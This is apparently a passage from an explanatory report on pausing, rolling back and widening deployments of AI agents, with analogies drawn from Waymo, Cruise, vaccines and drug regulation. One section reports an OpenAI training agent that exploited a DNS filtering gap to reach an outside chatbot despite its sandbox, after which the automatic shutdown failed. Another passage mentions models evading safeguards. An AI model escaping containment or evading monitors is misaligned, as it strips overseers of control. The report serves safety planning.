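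During the pause, investigators found nine more cases, for a total of 15 among nearly eight million doses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would cause 26 to 45 further clotting cases over six months and prevent 600 to 1,400 deaths from COVID-19. Regulators lifted the pause on April 23. In May 2022, when other vaccines were plentiful and nine people had died from the clots, the Food and Drug Administration limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

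Sarepta's Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In March 2025 the company reported that a teenager who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. It reported a second such death on June 15, 89 days later, and stopped supplying the therapy for patients unable to walk, while patients who could walk continued to receive it. Sarepta restricted the therapy for one group of patients, much as Waymo's freeway halt restricted driving on one type of road.

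Sarepta and the Food and Drug Administration soon disagreed over how far the restriction should extend. In July, news emerged that a man had died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which was for a different disease but used the same carrier virus. The agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, arguing that it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk, but then agreed to pause. A week later the agency allowed shipments for those patients to resume, and in November it removed the approval for patients unable to walk and added its strongest warning about liver failure. Agent developers may face similar disputes when two products run on the same model and only one has caused harm.

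### Cruise and missing information

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise did not disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian when the two met the day after the crash, and officials learned of it from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging.

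A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has reason to doubt its account of others. It then can't reliably estimate the chance of a fault or decide which roads are safe, so a narrow restriction is hard to justify. California barred Waymo only from freeways, but it stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars. Cruise paused its service nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. For an agent developer, the equivalent would be an incident report that omits what the agent did after the first error. Whoever oversees the stage should treat a serious omission as a reason to halt, even if the harm it concealed was small.

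### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, OpenAI halted development of its most capable models. On September 20, an agent training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It used the gap to ask an outside chatbot a question, although its training environment was supposed to block such access.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI's procedures made halting the default, but this did not help when the shutdown mechanism failed. The procedures, which OpenAI had announced in August, called for staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30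 minutes that an alert was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. The date comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型訓練* (2026). Because the pause delayed OpenAI's research but took no service away from customers, it provides little evidence about how readily the company would withdraw an agent on which thousands of businesses depend.

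OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's protections from training to public release. For research, these include a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment.

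The 35 seconds start at the decision, so the system would not have shortened the 15 minutes before the September alert. It could have saved most of the two and a half hours that followed, if someone or something had given the order. A large group of agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before they stopped.

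### What halting an agent involves

An agent that has stopped producing output may still have work under way elsewhere. It may have scheduled a payment for Friday, started a program on a rented computer, or passed part of a task to another company's agent. To stop all of this, the developer has to revoke the agent's logins and access keys, cancel its queued work and tell the customer's bank to refuse its payments. That requires an up-to-date list of everything the agent can reach, stored where the agent can't change it.

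Stopping an agent suddenly can cause harm. If the agent pays a bill but stops before recording the payment, a clerk may pay it again. If it stops after deleting the old copy of a file but before finishing the new one, the customer loses both. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to take it safely out of traffic. Engineers should therefore test a stopping procedure as carefully as any other behaviour.

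How quickly the company should stop the agent depends on the suspected fault. If the agent has trouble matching suppliers to accounts, the company can block new payments and let it finish filing documents. If the agent appears to be evading its restrictions, the company should cut it off at once, even if that leaves some tasks half-finished. Staff can then use the logs to list the steps the agent completed in each task, since its own account may be wrong.

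Customers also come to depend on the agent. An office that has moved its payments clerk to other work can't pay 300 bills by hand on the day of a halt, and late payments may bring fees or interrupt supplies. The cost of halting, *C*, therefore tends to grow during a rollout, and a calculation from the first stage will be out of date by the fifth. The company could limit this cost by having customers keep a manual procedure and practise it one afternoon per stage. It can also withdraw one permission at a time, so that an office that loses automatic payments can still use the agent to read invoices and prepare payments for a clerk.

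*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the software. It changes what the agent does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. The earlier version may also inherit faulty notes that the newer one saved to memory. Engineers can restore a damaged document from a backup, but they can't unsend an email, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money. If a supplier has already shipped goods on a mistaken order, correcting the customer's records won't bring the goods back.

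Delaying some actions allows more of them to be cancelled before they take effect. If the company holds each payment for two hours and makes 10,000 payments spread evenly over a 40-hour week, about 500 will be waiting at any moment, and a halt could cancel them all. For actions that have already taken effect, the company has to find and warn the people involved. Health officials did this in 2021, when they told recent recipients of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine which symptoms to watch for. The office-agent company should be able to list every supplier that the suspect version paid.

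### Resuming and testing a fix

California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, but it has not published a numerical threshold for reliability. OpenAI set an even looser condition in September, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Such a condition leaves the judgement to the company, which is also the one that delay hurts.

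OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues for a firmer rule under which developers must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. For the office agent, the document could state what caused the fault, how engineers know this, what they changed, and what result would prove them wrong. Someone who isn't responsible for the company's sales should approve it.

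Engineers can test a fix by replaying the situations in which the agent failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test, which the company ran after pausing internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The results are encouraging, though OpenAI gave no counts and judged the severity itself.

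A replay may not reproduce the failure even without a fix, so engineers should run the old version too. If the old version fails in 30% of replays, a new version with an ineffective fix would still pass five in a row about 17% of the time and ten in a row about 3% of the time. If the old version never fails in the replays, a pass by the new version is not evidence that the fix works.

The tests should also include new variations, since a fix may work only for the exact cases engineers studied. A car that has learned to avoid one arrangement of cones may still enter a road closure marked by a different one. Engineers must also check whether the fix causes new faults. An agent that stops paying unfamiliar suppliers will misdirect fewer payments, but it may leave a customer without electricity.

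After these tests, the company can restart with a few customers and have clerks approve each payment. Waymo's continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel likewise provides new evidence while a person can still intervene. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the company wants to show. The faulty version in the earlier example misdirected 21 payments in 10,000. By the rule of three, about 1,430 payments without an error would exclude a rate that high, but it would take 15,000 to exclude a rate twice as high as the clerks'. The company could therefore learn fairly soon that it had removed most of the fault, and restore automatic payments only after the longer test.

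For Waymo, the relevant count is the number of freeway closures its cars encounter. If cars running the old software drove into one closure in 50, cars running the new software would have to encounter about 150 separate closures without entering any to rule out that rate, and 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

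## Judging what one market's record says about the next

Waymo could collect most of the data it needs on freeway closures around Phoenix and still not know how its cars will handle closures in Miami. Every expansion raises this problem, because a company has the least evidence about the place it is about to enter. How much it should rely on evidence from markets already open depends on how much results have differed between those markets, and on whether anyone can explain the differences.

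### Four cities in one study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started from 1,692 federal crash records covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads or under manual control, or weren't really crashes, leaving 736.

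Human drivers don't report every bump to the police, so the researchers read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They ignored the cost of the car's sensors, which a slight knock can damage. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which if anything makes the cars look worse. Of the 159 crashes that qualified, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. For human drivers, the team used police records and official mileage from the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways.

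| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |
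| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

Teoh and colleagues give a range only for the four cities combined. The ranges for individual cities can be calculated from their crash counts, assuming that those counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human crash rates are exact.

Austin's result is consistent with a wide range of crash rates. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes on average over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had two. If the cars were 68% safer than human drivers in Austin, as they were overall, they would still have had about a one in eight chance of two or more crashes.

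The ranges for Phoenix and San Francisco don't overlap, so those two reductions probably do differ. But the cars may have driven about equally well in both places. Their own crash rates, 1.10 and 1.56, are close enough for chance to explain the gap, whereas the human rate in Phoenix is nearly double San Francisco's. Reporting differences may explain some of that. Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California, and Waymo (2025) notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The San Francisco figure also covers Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself. On Waymo's own injury figures, the order reverses, and San Francisco has the larger reduction. A company that compares markets by percentage reduction may therefore be measuring differences in how police record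 crashes rather than in how well its cars drive.

Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, which doesn't contradict the institute's result. Waymo's figure includes only injury crashes, and nobody was hurt in either of the two Austin crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. It also covers 21.1 million miles up to June 2026, 38 times as many as the institute had. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the institute's 1.44, because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and crowded districts. The extra miles matter more than the choice of benchmark, since Waymo's rate of 0.52 would still be 64% below the institute's benchmark.

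The researchers warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo has yet to enter, or to other companies. They could not study other companies' crash rates because only Waymo publishes adequate mileage data. They would require every company to report its miles by month, place and whether a human was supervising. They also want the federal agency to mark the best record of each crash, state who was driving at the moment of impact, use the same injury scale as the police, and stop companies from redacting entire crash accounts.

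Reading accounts by hand is also slow. The study's data ended 19 months before publication, and in that time Waymo's driverless mileage grew from about 50 million to more than 250 million. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

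### The credibility formula

Insurers have to set a premium for a new city before anyone there has made a claim. Their usual tool is *credibility theory*, which mixes a market's own record with the average of all markets. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies it to Waymo. The weight on a city's own record is

*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

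where *w* is the city's exposure in miles and *K* is the exposure at which its own record and the average count equally. Analysts calculate *K* by dividing how much results vary within a city by how much the true rates vary between cities. If results within each city are erratic, *K* is large and a city needs many miles before its own record counts for much. If cities truly differ a great deal, *K* is small, because the average is then a poor guide to any one of them.

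Jang took 648 crashes from the federal reports for June 2025 to April 2026. He used Waymo's announcements to estimate a total of about 116 million miles, which he divided among four cities. His rates are higher than the institute's because companies must report many minor crashes.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight *Z* | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
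| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. For Austin, *Z* is 7.29 / (7.29 + 56), or 0.115. The average rate, 5.59, gets the remaining weight of 0.885, so the estimate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1.

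That is a very low weight for a city with 74 crashes. At the average rate Austin would have had about 41, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance alone. The weight is low because Jang measured the variation within each city from its results by quarter and software version, and those results varied far more than chance would explain. He also derives a version of the formula that treats chance as the only source of variation within a city. With his fitted value for the differences between cities, that version gives Austin a weight of about 0.91 and an estimate near 9.6. Austin's own record can therefore get about a tenth of the weight or nine-tenths, depending on whether the analyst treats changes from quarter to quarter as noise.

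The mileage for Austin also looks wrong. Jang divided the miles according to each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025, which understates a city where the service was growing fast. Waymo had driven 3.22 million miles in Austin by the end of June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 10.72 million by the end of December, according to Waymo. The difference of 7.5 million miles is already more than the 7.29 million Jang allows for a period that runs to April 2026. Interpolating between Waymo's published totals gives about 14 million miles for the whole period, and a crash rate near 5 per million miles instead of 10. The same correction puts the rates in all four cities between roughly 3.5 and 6.

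Most of the apparent difference between cities therefore came from an error in counting use. The low weight happened to make Austin's estimate more accurate, since 6.1 is much closer to the corrected rate than 10.15 is. A company can't rely on that, because a low weight would have hidden a real problem in Austin just as much.

### Weighing similar cities more heavily

The basic formula borrows equally from every city, although Phoenix is presumably a better guide to Denver than to Boston. Jang therefore tried to measure how alike cities are. He divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across and described each by its roads, junctions, land use, population, commuting habits and past fatal crashes. He then trained a small neural network to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. He averaged the positions of each city's hexagons and turned the distance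 *d* between two cities' averages into a similarity, exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²). Identical cities score 1, and he chose ℓ so that the median pair of cities scored 0.5.

The similarity determines how strongly one city's result affects the forecast for another. Suppose a new city has a similarity of 0.8 to the only city with a record. On a logarithmic scale, the new city's forecast moves 80% of the way from the average to the other city's result. The variance of the new city's own effect falls by 0.8², or 64%. If several cities are already open, the calculation also accounts for how similar they are to each other, so that two near-identical cities don't count twice.

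Boston and San Francisco have a similarity score of 0.87, and Austin and Phoenix, the most similar pair, score 0.91. But Austin and Phoenix have the highest and lowest crash rates in Jang's data. With the corrected mileage, their rates are much closer, at about 5 and 3.5.

Jang then forecast crash rates for three cities as if Waymo had no record there. The last column shows his medians multiplied by 6.1, for the reason given below the table.

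| New city | Most similar open city | Similarity | Median forecast per million miles | 95% range | Median × 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

The ranges are too wide to be much use. Miami's upper limit is about 250 times its lower one. The medians are also oddly low, since all three are less than half the rate in Phoenix, the safest of the four cities in the data.

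The likely cause is that Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. The model he fitted adds that effect to an overall level, the effects of roads and weather, and an effect for the city. One version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and its fitted effect is 1.81, which multiplies the crash rate by e^1.81, or 6.1. Including it brings all three medians within the range of the observed cities. This correction is approximate, because the fitted effects are uncertain and depend on one another, and the ranges can't be rescaled in the same way. But an insurer who used the printed medians would probably charge about a sixth of the right premium. Jang also treats three crashes in a new city's first million miles as a bad start, although the four open cities averaged more than five.

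Jang tested whether similarity between cities helps predict crashes by leaving out each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model that gave every city the same crash rate did very badly. All the models that let cities differ did much better, but the one that ignored similarity scored slightly higher than the one that used it. Four cities are too few to settle the question. In simulations where similarity worked exactly as he assumed and each city had 40 crashes, he needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of seeing his measure beat a simpler one. Waymo now operates in more than twelve cities, but its safety hub gives mileage for only five areas.

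### Flooded roads

Cities with similar streets can have different hazards. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek. Waymo had begun offering rides in San Antonio, Dallas, Houston and Orlando only that February, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

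Waymo's older markets had provided little experience with flooded roads. By the end of 2025, Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 94% of its driverless miles, and all three are dry for much of the year. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on wet roads. Phoenix does have flash floods, so the hazard was not new, but millions of miles on dry roads provide no evidence about flooded ones. Jang's similarity scores would not have revealed the risk either, because none of the features used to calculate them describes rainfall or drainage.

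The fault was not limited to the market where the accident happened. On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high flood risk, and four days later its safety board decided to recall the software in all 3,791 affected vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated May 11, acknowledges the recall and describes the permanent fix as still under development.

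More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on May 20, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to decide when to restrict its cars, but this car reached the water before any alert was issued, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had already been closed since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company had applied what it learned in San Antonio to its other markets within a day, but the precaution depended on an alert being issued before a road flooded.

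New hazards can also appear in existing markets. Waymo's construction-zone recall, described in FOX6 News' *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026), arose in Arizona and California, the company's oldest states, after it added freeways.

### How medicine carries evidence across borders

Drug regulators used to demand that companies repeat large trials in each country, which delayed useful drugs and exposed more patients to experiments whose answer was already fairly clear. In 1998 what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for regulators, issued a guideline called E5, under which companies consider what might make patients in a new region respond differently. These factors include patients' own traits, such as genes, body weight or kidney function, and their surroundings, such as diet, climate and medical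 practice.

If the drug seems insensitive to these differences, the regulator may accept the foreign trials. Otherwise it can ask for a *bridging study*, a smaller local study to check whether the earlier results apply. This may be a simple comparison of drug levels in the blood or a full trial at several doses. E5 lists warning signs that a drug may act differently in a new region, including a narrow gap between a useful dose and a harmful one, heavy dependence on a single enzyme, and likely use alongside other medicines.

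The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin shows why the check is worthwhile. The same dose produces blood levels about twice as high in Asian patients as in white patients, and too much of the drug can damage muscle. American regulators therefore advise a starting dose of 5 mg for Asian patients, half of a common starting dose for others. Japan approved a maximum of 20 mg a day, compared with 40 mg in the United States.

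A later guideline, E17 (2017), encourages companies to run one trial in several regions at once. The company decides beforehand how many patients each region will contribute and which regions are alike enough to combine. Regulators then check whether the results are consistent across regions, without requiring each region to prove the benefit on its own.

Such comparisons produce many false differences. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, and the drug works equally well everywhere. A region with a tenth of the patients has about a 15% chance of showing the drug doing worse than the control. With ten such regions, the chance that at least one shows this is about 80%. Austin's result in the institute's study could easily be a false difference of this kind.

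Some regional differences are harder to dismiss. A trial of the blood thinner ticagrelor, published in 2009, enrolled 18,624 patients in 43 countries. Overall, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack, had a stroke or died from vascular causes, compared with 11.7% of those on the older drug clopidogrel. In North America, the rate was higher on ticagrelor, at 11.9% compared with 9.6% on clopidogrel. Investigators examined 37 possible explanations and found that only aspirin dose accounted for much of the difference, because American doctors often prescribed far more aspirin alongside the drug. The difference may still be due to chance, but American regulators took the aspirin explanation seriously enough to approve ticagrelor with a warning against daily aspirin doses above 100 mg, so that American patients would take it under the conditions in which the foreign results seemed to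 hold.

### What changes for an agent

For the office-agent company, doctors' prescribing habits correspond to the way customers and banks handle payments. It could list what changes between Canada and a new country, and choose a measurement for each item before opening there:

| What changes | Possible effect on the agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Language | It misreads a due date or a warning | Errors on tasks written by local speakers |
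| Law | It does something legal only in Canada | Failures on a list of forbidden actions drawn up by local lawyers |
| Websites | It fills in an unfamiliar form wrongly | Test tasks completed on the sites customers use most |
| Payment systems | A wrong payment goes through, or can't be recovered | Share of deliberate test errors that the bank stops |
| Fraud | It trusts a forgery that local clerks would recognise | Share of recent local scams that deceive it |
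| User habits | Clerks approve payments without reading them | Share of planted errors that clerks catch |

Differences between markets can make a new one safer or more dangerous. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account before a transfer, which should catch some of the agent's mistakes in Ireland. Japan requires a skill that Canadian payments would not test. Transfers there identify the recipient in katakana, a phonetic script, so the agent must work out how to pronounce a supplier's name from characters that may have several readings.

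Comparing the agent's tasks in two countries is more informative than giving the countries a single similarity score, which would conceal differences that affect the error rate. Suppose the agent misdirects 1 in 10,000 payments when the invoice is typed and 5 in 10,000 when it is scanned. In Canada, 90% of invoices are typed and 10% are scanned, so the overall rate is 1.4 in 10,000. In Japan, 40% are typed, 40% are scanned and 20% follow a format that no Canadian customer uses. The familiar formats would contribute 2.4 errors per 10,000 payments. If the agent misdirects 1 in 100 payments in the unfamiliar format, that format would contribute another 20. Japan's overall rate would then be 22.4 in 10,000, which is 16 times Canada's, even though 80% of its invoices are in formats the agent has handled in Canada.

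The company could run its own bridging study on the unfamiliar fifth of invoices by having the agent prepare payments from 300 of them while local accountants check each payment before any money moves. If all 300 are right, the rule of three excludes error rates above about 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Excluding rates above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 invoices, all handled correctly. A small study can therefore show that the agent handles Japanese invoices badly, but it can't show that the agent is as accurate in Japan as in Canada.

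How much one market's record says about the next also depends on the type of harm. If the agent obeys hidden instructions in an email, the weakness probably lies in the model and will appear wherever customers receive email. Misdirected payments depend more on local forms and banks, so the company should give Canada's record less weight when estimating that risk elsewhere. Bad results are also more likely than good ones to recur in a new market. An agent that paid a forged invoice in Toronto would probably pay a similar one in Dublin, but an agent that resisted every Canadian fraud may never have encountered the kind that Irish criminals use.

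Credibility weights can help once several markets are open. But with only three countries, the company can hardly estimate *K*, because three rates are too few to show how much countries truly differ. It would have to assume a value and check whether its conclusion still holds when that value is several times larger or smaller.

### Evidence that agents behave differently by language

Published evidence on whether an agent's record in one market carries over to another comes mostly from tests in different languages. In *MAPS*, Hofman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 agent tasks from English into at least ten other languages. The tasks came from four existing tests covering everyday research, programming, mathematics and resistance to attacks. Agents performed worse and were less secure outside English. The drop varied by task and tended to be larger when more of the input was in the other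 language, so an agent that follows a Japanese request on an English website may be safer than one that works entirely in Japanese.

The 2026 report *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of two language models in ten languages by government AI institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. The tests examined written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that act.

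The institutes also found that automated graders, when checked against human reviewers, were less reliable in some languages than in others. If a company uses a language model to check its agent, and both misread the same Japanese invoice, the error rate in Japan will look lower than it is. In each country, the company should have people who know the language and the local paperwork check a random sample, and measure how often they disagree with the grader.

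Translation tests probably understate the differences between markets, because a translated task keeps its original setting. A fraudulent Canadian invoice translated into Japanese still has a Canadian layout, a Canadian bank and the style of a Canadian fraudster. Only tasks collected in Japan would include the differences that translation leaves out. Developers already have such tasks in their logs and could publish error and harm rates by country, along with the amount of use, as Waymo does for its cities.

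## Deciding when and how fast to widen

Suppose the office-agent company finishes a stage in Canada without an alarm and has good reason to think its next customers will resemble its present ones. It still has to decide whether the record justifies widening, and how many customers to admit. The lack of an alarm isn't enough to decide either question, because a stage too small to reveal a fault will usually end without an alarm.

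### A separate test for widening

The company raises an alarm when it has strong evidence that the agent is worse than the clerks, but before widening, it should have strong evidence that the agent is not much worse. Drug researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test. The company first sets the error rate it would not accept, and widens only if the results rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

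Suppose clerks misdirect one payment in 10,000 and the company won't accept a rate of two in 10,000. The table shows what the company should do after a single check at the end of a stage.

| Payments in the stage | Widen at | Unclear | Raise the alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | never | 0 to 3 errors | 4 or more |
| 50,000 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 100,000 | 12 or fewer | 13 to 15 | 16 or more |

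A stage of 10,000 payments can reveal a problem but is too small to justify widening, because even if the agent makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000. With 100,000 payments, an agent exactly as accurate as the clerks passes 79% of the time, and one with twice their error rate passes 4% of the time.

### How far a clean record stretches

After *n* tasks without a harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the rate of harm. If the next stage has *kn* tasks, the expected number of harms in it could be as high as 3/*n* × *kn* = 3*k*. The *n* cancels out, so the risk depends on how large the next stage is compared with the number of harm-free tasks so far.

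To calculate the chance of at least one harm, the company must also assume how likely each rate was before it had any data. The simplest assumption is a *flat prior*, which treats every rate as equally likely. After *n* clean tasks, the probability density of a rate *p* is then approximately *n* *e*^(−*np*). At that rate, the chance of no harm in the next *kn* tasks is *e*^(−*knp*). Averaging over all rates gives

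∫ *n* *e*^(−*np*) *e*^(−*knp*) d*p* = 1/(1 + *k*)

so the chance of at least one harm is *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Next stage compared with all clean use so far | Upper bound on expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.5 | 33% |
| Equal | 3 | 50% |
| Three times as large | 9 | 75% |
| Ten times as large | 30 | 91% |

The flat prior is pessimistic about an agent that has already done well in testing, because it treats a 50% failure rate as being as likely as a tiny one. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to low rates. It yields a 29% chance of harm in a next stage of the same size and a 70% chance in one ten times larger. Under either prior, a company that expands tenfold on a clean record should be ready for its first harm.

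Smaller steps limit how many people are harmed before the company learns of a fault. Suppose the company stops at the end of the first stage in which someone is harmed. It should expect about 1.4 harms before stopping if each stage has as many tasks as all earlier use combined, and about four if each stage has ten times as many, almost regardless of how rare the fault is. But smaller steps require more stages. Growing from 1,000 tasks to about a million takes ten stages with the smaller steps and three with the larger ones.

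These figures assume that someone notices every harm before the stage ends and that the new tasks resemble the old ones. If the next stage is in another country, the company may give its old record only partial weight, which makes *n* smaller and *k* larger.

### Harm budgets

A *harm budget* is the maximum expected number of harms of a given severity allowed in a stage. Dividing the budget by the upper bound on the rate of those harms gives the largest stage the company can run. Suppose the office agent has completed 30,000 tasks.

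| Severity | Example | Cases so far | Upper bound per 10,000 tasks | Budget | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A misfiled document | 60 | 25 | 200 | 80,000 tasks |
| Serious | A payment lost for weeks | 0 | 1 | 5 | 50,000 tasks |
| Irreversible | A medical file sent to a stranger | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 tasks |

The strictest budget sets the limit, so the company could run only 1,000 more tasks. To run 50,000 within the same budget, it would need a record of 1.5 million tasks without an irreversible harm. Few companies could collect that much evidence at an early stage.

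Restricting what the agent can do would work better. Suppose engineers add a filter on outgoing files and test it with 300 planted leaks. If the filter stops all of them, the rule of three suggests that at most about 1% of leaks would get through. The irreversible budget then allows 100,000 tasks, and the serious budget becomes the limit at 50,000. This estimate holds only if the planted leaks resemble the ones the agent would cause.

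If serious harms reach five before the stage ends, the company should stop, even if no statistical test has raised an alarm. It should also publish the budgets, because suppliers and patients bear some of these risks and otherwise have no chance to object.

### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* reports that the company reviews its system before making safety-relevant software updates, entering a new area or introducing a new vehicle. Favarò and colleagues describe twelve criteria, which fall into three groups.

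| What the criteria test | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether engineers have found the hazards and met their own requirements | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| How the car drives | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; road rules; pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity situations |
| How the company handles faults | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety |

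Waymo tests collision avoidance in conflicts that other road users start, and compares the car's performance with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. It predicts collision risk by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended, and compares the result with human crash rates. Impeded progress covers cars that stop where they shouldn't or get stranded. Under conservative severity estimates, staff judge each software bug by the worst outcome it could plausibly cause.

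Approval goes through three levels. Each method's owner proposes targets and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews those reports and drafts a recommendation. The safety board then approves or rejects the release and decides how widely to deploy it. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

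Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They also say that no criterion formally outranks the others and that the company combines the results by judgement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how badly a release could do on one criterion and still go ahead.

The road-rules criterion includes success rates per encounter. Outsiders lacked such figures when Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin. The software in those cars, and in those that drove into floods and construction zones, had presumably passed reviews of this kind. The reviews may have prevented worse releases, but passing one does not guarantee that the software will avoid such errors.

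### Two agencies in California

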